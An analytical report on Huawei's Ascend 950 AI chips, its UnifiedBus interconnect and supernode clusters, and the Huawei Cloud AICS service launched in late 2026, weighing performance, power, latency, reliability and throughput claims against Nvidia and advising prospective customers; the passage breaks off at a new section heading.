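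Huawei's power ratings allow only a rough comparison of energy efficiency with Nvidia. The 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 draws about 100 kilowatts, which gives 0.59 PFLOPS in FP8 per kilowatt. The air-cooled Atlas 650E gives 0.44 at its maximum of 14.5 kilowatts. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, which gives about 1.55. By these ratings, Huawei's systems need 2.6 to 3.5 times as much electricity for the same peak arithmetic. Maximum ratings can differ a good deal from consumption under a real load, and Huawei would compare better in decode, which depends more on bandwidth.

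### What limits the single chip

Xu concluded that, because China lagged in chip manufacturing, Huawei had to plan around the processes it could get. US export controls keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC has to use older machines and build up fine patterns in several exposures, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

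SMIC probably makes the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process. Epoch AI names that process, as does a Chinese press report on the 950PR cited by TrendForce. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. A designer using N+3 can therefore fit only about half as many arithmetic units into the same area.

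The 950 has two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres each, down from two of about 665 in the 910C, although larger dies could have made up some of the difference. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield, the share of dies that come out without defects. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If 70% of dies the size of a phone chip (137 square millimetres) were free of defects, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies and 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would be. These percentages are only illustrative, since SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but they show why a smaller die makes sense on a difficult process and why Huawei would want to sell chips with a few cores switched off.

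Huawei mostly has to rely on SMIC's yields for the Ascend 950. It relied on them less for the Ascend 910C because many of that chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

Less is known about the memory. Huawei calls both types proprietary, which appears to mean that it helped design them. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, make most of the HBM for the 950DT, and that some of the chips use smuggled foreign HBM. It describes the smuggling estimate as highly speculative. If some chips do contain smuggled HBM, that weakens the best defence against the BIS warning, which is that the Ascend 950 contains nothing subject to US rules. A customer renting a cluster remotely has no way to find out who made its memory.

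### The Ascend 960 and contracts signed now

On 17 September 2026 David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the next generation of chips, with the Ascend 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 2025 roadmap had a single Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, so the 960DT is now due nine months earlier.

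Huawei planned for the 960 to deliver 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, twice the 950's performance. Forrester listed its memory as 288 GB at 9.6 TB/s, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gave the same figures for the 960DT after Wang's announcement. With that bandwidth, the 70-billion-parameter model could run at up to 137 tokens per second for a single user. However, the 950DT came out with a third less memory than planned, so the 960DT may also fall short of 288 GB. The same reduction would leave it with 192 GB.

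Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the 960 on the same N+3 process. Higher transistor density then couldn't provide the doubling, so Huawei would have to put larger dies, or more of them, in each package. Each added part makes the package more likely to fail, and each chip would also need more HBM, which is scarce. If the 960 launches early, it may therefore be available only in small numbers at first.

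Huawei plans to sell air-cooled supernodes with the 960 from the third quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones from the fourth quarter, 董 reports. Foreign customers got access to the 950 clusters two months after customers in China. If the 960 follows the same pattern, a company outside China is unlikely to rent a large cluster before the last months of 2027, although smaller servers could be available sooner.

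A one-year contract signed in December 2026 would end at about the time the Ascend 960 launches, so the new chip is little reason to avoid one. A three-year contract is riskier because it would also run past the launch of the Ascend 970, which Huawei plans for late 2028 with twice the speed of the 960, and probably past that of the 980 in 2029. If a 960 did twice the work of a 950 and cost 1.5 times as much to rent, the cost of each token would fall by a quarter, except for customers locked into the 950. A customer who needs capacity for several years would do well to negotiate a right to switch chips, or a price that falls when the new generation arrives.

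The contract should also specify the exact chip. The name "Ascend 950" covers versions with 96 to 144 GB of memory and 1.4 to 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so a customer who expects 57 tokens per second from the 70-billion-parameter model could get 20.

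## 2025 to 2026: joining thousands of chips into one machine

Matching one Nvidia B300 chip in FP4 arithmetic takes seven or eight 950DTs. Huawei's approach is to use more chips and connect them well enough that they don't spend their time waiting for one another. According to Xu, Huawei began researching these connections in 2019. The result is UnifiedBus (Lingqu in Chinese), a protocol and supporting hardware that link processors, memory and storage.

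### CloudMatrix384

Huawei first used UnifiedBus in the 384-chip supernode of March 2025, which Huawei Cloud rented out as CloudMatrix384. Three months later, engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow described the machine in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They reported that it fills 16 racks. Twelve racks hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend accelerators and four CPUs (general-purpose processors), and the other four hold only switches. Every server has a link to each of the 112 switch chips in those four racks, so any server can reach any other by an equally short route. Bandwidth between two servers is within 3% of the bandwidth inside one, and data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

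The engineers tested the machine with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each layer contains 256 small networks called experts, and each token goes to only eight of them. This reduces computation, but the chips have to send tokens back and forth in every layer, which makes R1 a demanding test of a network. The engineers used 160 accelerators for decode, with one expert on each of the two dies in every accelerator, and 96 for prefill.

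In decode, each accelerator produced 1,943 tokens per second while every user got a new token within 50 milliseconds. When the engineers tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538. In prefill, each accelerator processed 5,655 tokens per second. The prefill figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688, is a projection for work divided perfectly evenly among the experts.

Both measured results are about 90% of what Nvidia's H100 achieved per chip in published tests with SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The H100 served larger batches in decode, and both decode figures assume that a shortcut, in which the model predicts one token ahead, succeeds 70% of the time. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless rank the Ascend first in efficiency because they divide each chip's output by its peak arithmetic speed. This method favors the Ascend in decode because memory is usually the bottleneck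 there, and the Ascend has nearly the same memory bandwidth as the H100 but only about three quarters of its arithmetic speed.

Zuo and colleagues also tested UnifiedBus more directly. They stored the results of earlier prompts in a shared memory pool and had the accelerators fetch them, first over UnifiedBus and then over the ordinary data-centre network. Prefill was up to 1.52 times as fast with UnifiedBus. They also found that when they spread the experts over 256 dies instead of eight, the bandwidth each die achieved in sending out tokens fell from 71 to 54 gigabytes per second. They left this problem for later work.

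### How a chip fetches data from another cabinet

In a conventional cluster, a chip that is generating an answer cannot directly address the memory of another chip several cabinets away. If it needs part of the KV cache held there, its software must send a request through a network card, which wraps it in the network's format. Switches forward the request to the other server, where a second card unwraps it and gets the data. The reply goes through the same steps in reverse. If CPUs manage the exchange, they may also copy the data into their own memory on the way.

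Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's HiSilicon, writes in *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026) that such a round trip takes tens of microseconds with ordinary internet protocols, mostly because of software. AI clusters generally use a faster method called RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which network cards read and write distant memory without involving the CPUs. But the chip still has to send a message and wait for an answer.

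UnifiedBus gives all the memory in a supernode a single set of addresses. To read another chip's memory, a chip issues a "load" instruction with an address, just as it would to read its own. Its hardware detects that the address is on another chip and sends a small packet, which switches forward to that chip. The second chip's hardware reads the data and sends it back. No CPU has to approve the request or copy the data, and the packet keeps the same format all the way, so it doesn't need to be converted.

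Nvidia connects the 72 chips in a rack with NVLink and connects racks to each other with a different technology, InfiniBand or Ethernet. In a conversation with journalists that 董 published in September 2026, Liao compared this to a journey by plane, train and car, with time lost at every change. Liao estimated that moving a packet from NVLink to InfiniBand takes at least a microsecond, and that the equivalent step in UnifiedBus takes about 0.15 microseconds.

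Xu added that an Nvidia chip has 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth inside the rack but 0.2 TB/s outside it, and that UnifiedBus provides up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets. Nvidia's figures count traffic in both directions. UnifiedBus therefore has up to four times Nvidia's bandwidth between cabinets if Huawei's figure also counts both directions, and up to eight times if it counts only one.

The contrast is weaker in the links between supernodes. CloudMatrix384 used RoCE, a form of RDMA over Ethernet, to reach other supernodes, so the benefits of UnifiedBus ended at 384 chips. For the Ascend 950 generation, Huawei offers a choice between RoCE and UBoE, which carries UnifiedBus traffic over Ethernet and works with a customer's existing switches.

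Huawei's claims about latency, the delay before data arrives, range from 0.1 to 3 microseconds. In 2025, Xu gave a figure of 2.1 microseconds for chips in different cabinets. *Huawei unveils new UnifiedBus computing architecture for SuperPoDs and clusters* (Baldock, 2026) reports a cut in round-trip latency from 7 microseconds to 2. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives 0.2 microseconds for a single hop between devices and 3 for the whole journey. Liao's paper gives about 0.1 microseconds for a round trip.

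The lowest latency figure, 0.1 microseconds, is physically impossible across a whole supernode. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass fibre, so in that time a signal can travel at most 10 metres and back, even if the switches add no delay. Xu put the range of the optical links at more than 200 metres, and light takes 2 microseconds to travel 200 metres and back. The figure of about 2 microseconds is therefore the safest one for estimating how a large machine will behave. Liao's claim that UnifiedBus is 500 times faster compares it with internet protocols, while Baldock's figures show a gain of 3.5 times.

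Latency matters most for small messages. At 0.8 TB/s, 10 kilobytes take about 0.01 microseconds to send, so nearly all of a 2-microsecond trip is latency. A KV cache of 1.3 GB, enough for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, takes about 1,600 microseconds to send, so a latency of 2 or even 7 microseconds hardly matters.

### Peerium and nested parallelism

On 17 September 2026, Huawei (2026) announced Peerium, an architecture that it says will let a million processors work as one computer. Peerium combines UnifiedBus, its hardware, with a way of organising programs that Liao calls nested BSP.

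BSP stands for bulk synchronous parallel, a model that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced for programming many processors at once. The program runs in rounds, in which the processors each work on their own data, exchange results, and then wait at a "barrier" until all have finished. This makes a program much easier to reason about, but each round lasts as long as its slowest processor takes. If 999 chips finish in 10 milliseconds and one needs 12, the 999 are idle for a sixth of the round.

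In nested BSP, small groups of chips run many short rounds inside each long round of the whole machine. This suits language model training. Chips that share a single matrix multiplication have to combine their results constantly, so they belong in the same cabinet. Groups that train copies of the model on different texts only have to compare their corrections at the end of each training step, so they can sit in different halls.

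Traffic between chips is very uneven. In *UB-Mesh*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the training of one of Huawei's own models, with two trillion parameters. About 97% of the data moved between chips sharing a matrix operation or a long text, and only 1.3% between copies of the model. Their design therefore provides plenty of bandwidth between neighbouring chips and less over long distances, which saves on switches and optical parts. Xu told the journalists in 2026 that everyone would like the same speed inside a cabinet, between cabinets and between data centres. *UB-Mesh* suggests that training doesn't need uniform speed and that paying for it would be wasteful.

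The name Peerium refers to peers. In most computers a CPU directs the accelerators, so it becomes a bottleneck as the machine grows. In Huawei's design any processor can start a transfer, and a group of processors can synchronise without going through a central controller. Liao writes that a supernode of more than 8,000 chips can complete a barrier synchronisation in less than 10 microseconds.

Huawei claims in its press release that Peerium "breaks through the Turing paradigm". Liao's own paper describes the design more modestly, as "a continuation of von Neumann's idea, not a break from it". Most computers still follow the plan that von Neumann, a mathematician, set out in 1945. Liao also acknowledges that engineers already arrange AI training in nested groups by hand. Huawei adds hardware built in the same layers and software meant to do this arranging automatically. The paper contains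 no experiments, and joining a million processors remains a goal.

Some programs would not benefit. Tracing connections through a huge social network, for example, needs a little data from everywhere, so it cannot be cut into nearly independent parts. Liao advises keeping such work within one supernode.

### 64, 1,024, 8,192 or 256,000 cards

Reports on the Ascend 950 use "supernode" and "cluster" for machines of very different sizes. The table uses Huawei's listed figures for the 950DT in the Atlas 950 (0.92 PFLOPS in FP8 and 96 GB of memory) and a power draw of 100 kilowatts per compute cabinet. Switch cabinets and cooling would draw additional power.

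| Cards | Compute cabinets | FP8 peak (EFLOPS) | HBM (TB) | Power (MW) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.1 | One cabinet |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.94 | 98 | 1.6 | The cluster announced for Huawei Cloud |
| 8,192 | 128 | 7.5 | 786 | 12.8 | The largest Atlas 950 supernode |
| 262,144 | 4,096 | 241 | 25,166 | 410 | The "256,000-card" cluster |

The largest supernode also needs 32 cabinets of switches and about 1,000 square metres of floor space. Huawei presented it to foreign buyers at a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026 (Huawei, 2026). It first went on public display in Shanghai in July, according to *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026). Sugon, another Chinese manufacturer building large clusters, showed one with 100,000 cards at the same event, China Daily reported.

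Cloud customers get a cluster smaller than the maximum size. In September 2025, Huawei Cloud (2025) said it would enlarge its CloudMatrix supernode from 384 cards to 8,192. The cluster it announced a year later has 1,024, an eighth of that. ChinaTechNews describes an exhibition model with 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets.

The 256,000-card machine is a cluster of supernodes. Liao's paper gives its size as "256K". If the K means 1,024, as it often does in computing, the cluster has 262,144 cards, exactly 32 of the largest supernodes. In 2025, Xu announced a cluster twice as big for the end of 2026, with 64 supernodes and more than 520,000 chips.

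In its summary of Xu and Liao's session with journalists, Huawei (2026) describes the 256,000-card cluster as "currently being deployed and tested". Liao said the size suits the models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters that six or seven Chinese laboratories will want to train in the next two years. The size also takes account of how much power the grid can deliver to one site. By the table's figures, the compute cabinets alone would draw about 410 megawatts.

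Xu said at the same session that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. This is compatible with Huawei's announcement of commercial use if customers were already using a few early machines.

### What the 256 TB of memory contains

Huawei advertises 256 TB of globally addressable memory for the 1,024-card cluster. The accelerators' own memory accounts for only part of it. The 1,024 chips would have 147 TB in total at the 144 GB per chip that Huawei originally planned, or 98 TB with the 96 GB version. The 96 GB version leaves 158 TB unaccounted for, or about 154 GB per card.

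The most likely source is DDR, the ordinary memory attached to CPUs. Baldock's article describes DDR as additional memory that the accelerators reach over UnifiedBus, and CloudMatrix384 already pooled its CPU memory this way. Huawei's earlier figures left out DDR. The 1,152 TB that Xu announced in 2025 for the largest supernode equals 8,192 times 144 GB (at 1,024 GB per terabyte), so it was all HBM.

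Huawei's figure could also describe how much memory the machine can address, with less than that installed. A 48-bit address, a common length in processors, can cover exactly 256 TB if a terabyte is counted as 2^40 bytes. Huawei has not published a breakdown of the figure.

The difference matters to anyone training a very large model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, the corrections to them and running averages. A model with 10 trillion parameters therefore needs 160 TB, which is too much for 98 TB of HBM but would fit into 256 TB. Training would be slower, though, because a 950DT reads its own HBM at 4 TB/s but can receive data over UnifiedBus at about 0.84 TB/s at most, roughly a fifth as fast. Before signing a contract, a customer should ask how much of the 256 TB is installed and how much of that is HBM.

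### Does scale make up for a weaker chip?

Xu said in 2025 that the largest Atlas 950 supernode would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times its computing power. Nvidia's system would therefore be about 8.5 times as fast per chip, even though Nvidia counts each of the two dies in a package as a chip. The NVL144 fits into one rack and, by Huawei's figures, has a peak of about 1.2 EFLOPS in FP8. That makes it faster than the entire 1,024-card cluster, which fills 16 cabinets, not counting the switches.

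Adding chips makes up for low memory bandwidth better than it makes up for low compute. A 950DT has less than a fifth of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin chip, but 1,024 of them together have about 2.6 times as much as the 72 Rubin packages in a rack. Huawei's approach therefore suits decode better than prefill or training.

The network determines how much of that advantage a user sees. A single 950DT reads the 70-billion-parameter model in 17.5 milliseconds, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second. If 64 chips share the model, each reads its part in 0.27 milliseconds. But the chips also have to combine their results, typically twice in each of about 80 layers, or 160 times per token. If each exchange takes 2 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.32 milliseconds and the limit is about 1,700 tokens per second. At 7 microseconds, the limit is about 720. The 64 chips are therefore about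 30 times as fast as a single chip with 2-microsecond exchanges, and about 13 times as fast with 7-microsecond exchanges. Both results are optimistic because real exchanges take longer than a bare round trip, but they show why Huawei has worked so hard to shorten the delay by a few microseconds.

Almost all the evidence on training comes from Huawei, and it is mixed. According to Baldock, Huawei says models may use as little as 20% of the computing capacity of a conventional 100,000-chip cluster. Huawei (2025) claims that with UnifiedBus, effective computing power grows in proportion to cluster size. Liao and colleagues report at least 95% "linearity" in several training tasks, which means ten times as many chips do at least 9.5 times the work.

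Xu himself made a less favourable forecast, that the largest Atlas 950 supernode would have 17 times the training performance of the 384-chip machine with 21 times as many chips. Each new chip would then do about 80% of the training work of an old one. Losses from the greater size or the 950's slower 16-bit arithmetic could explain the drop, but Huawei has not published measurements from a full-size machine that would show the cause.

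More parts also mean more failures. Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would suffer a failure at least every 30 minutes even if each link lasted five years on average. (With 100,000 links, the arithmetic gives 26 minutes. The same paper expects such a cluster to have about a million optical modules, and if each of those lasted five years, one would fail every 2.6 minutes.)

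ChinaTechNews reports an average of 300 hours between hardware failures for 1,000 Ascend 950 chips. If failures are independent, the largest supernode would have a failure about every 37 hours, and the 256,000-card cluster would have one every 70 minutes. If each failure wiped out ten minutes of work, the big cluster would lose about a seventh of its time, while the loss for a 1,024-card customer would be trivial.

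Huawei tries to keep most failures from interrupting running programs. Xu said the optical links detect a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another path, so that programs aren't affected. The UB-Mesh design adds a spare accelerator to each rack of 64. It also uses short electrical cables where possible, because they fail less often than optical parts.

Liao and colleagues calculate that UB-Mesh makes a system about twice as cost-efficient as one with a conventional network that offers full bandwidth everywhere, with a performance loss of up to 7%. Their calculation compares ways of connecting the same chips, so it does not show that a Huawei cluster is cheaper than an Nvidia one. There seems to be no independent comparison of the two.

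Huawei's systems need roughly three times as much power as Nvidia's H200 servers for the same peak arithmetic. Liao replies that moving data uses more than 80% of the energy in large clusters, so a better network should save much of it. That percentage comes from Huawei's own UnifiedBus website. Liao also defends the floor space the machines take up, arguing that space is cheap compared with chips and that cabinets placed further apart are easier to cool.

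Xu maintains that Huawei's strength in connecting chips makes up for the weakness of each one. That is plausible for a customer who can get enough chips and cheap electricity, particularly for inference. But this strategy needs a lot of chips, and Xu told the same journalists that Huawei could not make enough. If Epoch AI's production estimate is right, the 256,000-card cluster alone would take about three quarters of the 950DTs that Huawei can make in 2026.

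## September 2026: the cloud service is announced and opens in China

On 18 September 2026, the day after Huawei announced Peerium, Zhou Yuefeng told the same Shanghai conference that Huawei Cloud would rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November. Huawei (2026) had introduced the service's name, AICS, on 5 June, for clusters of more than 100,000 cards with up to 200 EFLOPS in total. That is about 2 PFLOPS per card, which matches the FP4 speed planned for the Ascend 950. No earlier Ascend chip could reach that speed, so Huawei had evidently designed the service around the new chip.

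Huawei's English press release omits the detail that matters most to a foreign buyer worried about the BIS warning, the name of the chip. The release, reproduced in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Cloud Rolls Out Enterprise AI Products Across the Board* (2026), calls the product only "the latest AICS". The Chinese version, published in e-works' *华为云企业级AI产品全面落地 做最开放的Agentic Cloud*, calls it the Lingqu Ascend 950 computing cluster service.

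### What a customer rents

Huawei did not list cluster sizes in either version. TechNode linked the service to the 1,024-card cluster, and Huawei offers the underlying Atlas 950 hardware with either 64 or 1,024 accelerators. A 64-accelerator cabinet would be a natural smallest unit for the cloud service too, although a cloud company can divide a cabinet among several customers.

The closest existing product to AICS is Lite Cluster, part of Huawei Cloud's AI platform, ModelArts, though AICS may differ in the details. According to Huawei Cloud's documentation, *ModelArts Service Selection*, Lite Cluster gives customers direct access to Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns jobs to machines and restarts jobs that stop. Customers can also log in to individual servers. *Enabling Lite Cluster Resources*, another Huawei Cloud document, explains that they choose between ordinary servers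 and supernodes when they order. According to the company's *Lite Cluster & Server Introduction*, one pool of Ascend chips can combine different billing periods, so a company could rent some servers by the year for its chatbot and add others for a two-week training run.

Huawei introduced a scheduler called VolcanoNext alongside AICS in June. It lets training and inference share a pool of chips, so chips that serve an online shop by day can train a model at night. If a job needs eight chips in one server but the eight free chips are spread across eight servers, the scheduler can also move small jobs around until one server is empty. Huawei claims that these features raise hardware utilization by more than 30%.

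The storage system, Context Memory Storage (CMS), holds the KV caches of long conversations. At the earlier example's 160 kilobytes per token, an AI agent with a million-token history has a 160 GB cache, more than a 950DT can hold. Recomputing it each time the agent resumes work would be slow and expensive. Huawei advertises petabyte-scale storage, and one petabyte can hold about 6,000 such caches. But customers who signed up on 30 September could not yet use CMS, which Zhou said Huawei Cloud would offer in the first quarter of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为周跃峰：昇腾950智算集群将于9月30日启用* (2026).

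Customers of the per-token service, Agentic MaaS, do not have to manage schedulers or storage. They can choose from models by companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Kimi and MiniMax, according to IT168's report on the keynote, or let Huawei Cloud choose. Its router sends each request to the model that seems to suit it best, and the customer can set it to favour quality, efficiency or a balance of the two. If a chip fails, Huawei Cloud has to keep the model available. A customer training its own model on a rented cluster also has to make sure its work survives the failure.

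### 950PR or 950DT?

Huawei did not specify the version of the chip in either press release, but the evidence favours the 950DT. The cluster that TechNode describes, with 1,024 cards and 256 TB of addressable memory, matches the specifications of Huawei's Atlas 950, which uses 950DTs, 64 to a cabinet. Huawei also advertises the service for training, which the 950DT is designed for. A September launch also fits Chen Lin's August date for the 950DT on Huawei Cloud, which WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported too.

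ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) seems to contradict this. Published on 20 November and citing the South China Morning Post, it says that a cluster opened the week before was the first in China to use the 950DT. If that were true, Huawei Cloud's Chinese customers would have been using a different chip in October, presumably the 950PR. However, the headline calls it only the first "export" cluster, meaning one for customers abroad, which is compatible with a domestic service having used the 950DT since September.

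Xu's remark that 950DT supernodes were still in testing is harder to dismiss. Huawei Cloud may have started with a few early machines, or used 950PRs for part of the work, such as prefill. The 950DT is still the best guess for the chip in any cluster sold for training.

### How a training job survives a failure

The chips in a training job wait for one another in every round, so one failed chip stops them all, and the data in its memory is lost.

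The standard protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training job. It contains the model's parameters, the running averages that guide their adjustment, and the job's position in the training data, so that the program does not read the same texts twice. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a checkpoint takes up about 1.2 to 1.4 TB. After a failure, the operator has to notice the fault, find the broken part, swap in a spare, restart the program on every machine and load the last checkpoint. The program then repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

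Reading from storage can take up much of this time. At 5 GB per second, loading 1.3 TB takes more than four minutes. Improving the storage protocol halved the time a cloud cluster with 18,432 NPUs took to resume from a checkpoint, according to *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*.

Huawei claims that AICS recovers from faults within 10 minutes, thanks to a "five-level fast recovery mechanism with full-chain observability". Full-chain observability means monitoring everything from the chips and the network to the customer's program. This helps locate faults, because a fault in one chip often looks like a general standstill, with a thousand chips waiting and no clear sign of which one failed.

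Huawei did not explain the five levels in the announcement. Recovery systems with several levels generally try the least disruptive repair first. They might resend a lost packet, then switch to another link, restart a single process, replace a server and, as a last resort, reload the whole job from a checkpoint. Huawei lists Atlas 950 features that would fit the early steps: automatic retransmission, links that keep working when some of their lanes fail, and backup paths for the optical connections between cabinets. For the later steps, Huawei's MindCluster cluster software includes fault diagnosis and "Resumable Training". Any link between these features and the five levels is a guess.

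### What ten minutes is worth

Fast recovery is more useful when jobs fail often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 1,024 chips would fail about every two days.

Such a job would fail about 20 times in 40 days. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, the customer loses a little over three hours, or 0.35% of the time. If each takes three hours because an engineer has to get up at night to find the fault, the customer loses 60 hours, or about 6%. A customer renting the cluster may be paying for those hours.

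Each failure also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, and repeating that work can easily take longer than the recovery itself. Suppose that saving a checkpoint stops the job for one minute. If the customer saves every 10 minutes, saving takes a tenth of the time. If it saves once a day, each failure loses 12 hours of work on average. With a failure every two days, the best interval is about 76 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take 1.3% of the time, and the total of 2.6% is more than seven times the share taken by the 10-minute recoveries.

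Many systems shorten the pause by copying the checkpoint into the CPUs' memory first and writing it to storage while training continues. If each save stops the job for only five seconds, the best interval between checkpoints falls to 22 minutes and the total loss to about 0.8%. Customers should therefore ask how quickly AICS saves checkpoints as well as how quickly it restarts jobs. They should also ask when the 10 minutes begin and end, because a job running again after 10 minutes may need another half hour to get back to where it was.

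Fast recovery matters far more on bigger machines. Based on ChinaTechNews' figure of 300 hours between hardware failures for 1,000 Ascend 950s, the 100,000 cards that Huawei advertised in June would have a failure every three hours. Ten-minute recoveries would take up about 5% of the time, and three-hour recoveries half of it.

### "40 days of stable training"

Huawei claims "over 40 days of stable training on cloud" in the English release and 40 days in the Chinese version. It did not define "stable" or give the number of chips in either, and the significance of the claim depends heavily on both.

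The strictest meaning would be 40 days without a failure. With 300 hours between failures for 1,000 chips, a 64-card cabinet would have about an 80% chance of running that long without one. A 1,024-card cluster would average about three failures in 40 days and have only a 4% chance of having none. These estimates assume that Huawei's hardware is very dependable. Meta attributed about 78% of its interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At Meta's rate of such faults, 1,024 chips would be interrupted about every 63 hours, nearly five times as often as the Ascend figure implies.

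For a large cluster, the claim more plausibly means that a job kept going for 40 days because the system recovered from each failure by itself. That would still be valuable, and it would explain why Huawei mentions the 40 days and the recovery mechanism together. But the customer would need to know how many interruptions there were and how much time the job lost to them, since a job that stops every day and always restarts could also count as stable.

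It is also unclear whether the 40-day figure came from a run on the 950DT. Chen had promised the chip to Huawei Cloud for August at the earliest, and Zhou spoke on 18 September, so the run would have had to start by 9 August. Huawei may have started one as soon as the chips arrived, or tested them earlier in its own laboratories. It may also have taken the figure from older hardware or a projection. No paying customer could have completed 40 days on the new service before 9 November. WinBuzzer also cited DeepSeek's reported problems with training on Huawei chips as a warning to customers.

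Huawei's other reliability figure, 99.95% availability, dates from June and applies to online services such as chatbots. It allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Two 10-minute recoveries would use up nearly all of that, unless other machines took over.

### 20% more tokens

Huawei also claims that AICS delivers 20% higher token throughput than "the previous generation of compute service". This presumably means the CloudMatrix384 service that Huawei Cloud announced in 2025, though Huawei did not name it. On stage, Zhou instead said that inference efficiency had risen by at least 20%, according to 华尔街见闻, which could mean tokens per chip, per kilowatt-hour or per yuan. Huawei did not specify the unit, the model or how long users had to wait for each token.

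*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) gives a more useful figure for the older machine: 2,400 tokens per second per Ascend 910C in decode, with about 50 milliseconds between tokens. If the new claim refers to the same test, a 950 would produce about 2,900 tokens per second.

In June, however, Huawei had claimed 5 million tokens per second for 1,000 cards, or 5,000 per card, with a delay of less than 10 milliseconds per token. This speed is more than twice Xiao's result, and the delay is much shorter. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, Zuo and colleagues got only 538 tokens per second from each chip of CloudMatrix384, and a ninefold improvement with the same model is hard to believe. Huawei may have used a much smaller model, included prompt tokens in the count, or measured speed and delay in separate tests. The June and September claims cannot both describe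 the same comparison.

The 20% gain is much more likely to be per chip than per cluster. A 1,024-card cluster has 2.7 times as many chips as CloudMatrix384, so a 20% gain for the whole cluster would mean that each new chip did less than half the work of an old one.

Huawei credits the improvement to software, specifically "coordinated optimization across scheduling, cache, and algorithms", but the hardware changed too. The 950DT has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, which could by itself explain a 20% gain in decode. In prefill, the hardware's contribution depends on the number format. The 910C reaches about 1.5 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, judging by the comparison with the H100 in Zuo and colleagues' paper. A 950DT in the Atlas 950 reaches 0.92 PFLOPS in FP8 and 1.78 in FP4. The new chip is therefore about 40% slower at 8 bits, and software would have to double the chip's output to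 produce a 20% gain. With FP4, the chip alone would provide most of the gain, but some precision would be lost.

So the same 20% gain could reflect excellent software or none at all. If it does come from software, Huawei Cloud could presumably bring much of it to its older clusters, which would make the new ones less attractive. For a customer, the cost per token on its own model matters most. If a 950 costs 20% more to rent than a 910C and produces 20% more tokens, the customer saves nothing.

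### The first weeks in China

Huawei announced on 18 September that "Agentic Infra", its name for a family of products that includes the scheduler and the storage, had served more than 3,500 customers. The Ascend 950 service opened 12 days later, so the figure doesn't show how many customers use that service.

Limited supply probably kept the service small at first, since Xu did not expect large-scale deliveries of 950DT supernodes before the end of the year. Chinese customers who came to Huawei Cloud in October were therefore competing for the early machines. Zhou had promised that the service would be fully available to customers abroad by the end of November.

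## September to December 2026: the software for running models on Ascend

On 30 September 2026, the day the Ascend 950 service opened in China, DeepSeek published free software components for the same chip. Most potential customers abroad have written their programs for Nvidia's chips. The amount of work needed to move to Ascend depends mainly on how low-level their own code is.

### From PyTorch to the chip

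Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free library for the Python programming language. A PyTorch instruction to multiply two matrices works on many kinds of chip. PyTorch passes the instruction to CUDA on an Nvidia machine. On an Ascend machine, an add-on called torch_npu passes it to CANN, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend. CANN then starts a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. CANN also includes HCCL, which lets chips exchange and combine results, as Nvidia's NCCL does.

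A program that uses only standard operations may need few changes. The developer installs torch_npu, replaces "cuda" with "npu" wherever the code specifies the device, and tests the result.

Companies that only want to run a finished model usually rely on a serving program such as vLLM, which batches requests and manages the KV cache. The Ascend version is a plugin, vLLM-Ascend, that replaces large parts of the original. According to the field study, it has only some of the CUDA version's features, and these vary by release. A customer who updates vLLM to get a new feature may find that it doesn't work on Ascend yet.

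Customers can often keep their applications as they are. Huawei's serving software, MindIE, accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced, according to Ascend's English product page. For a chatbot that already uses this format, the main change is the address it sends requests to.

### Why kernels do not carry over

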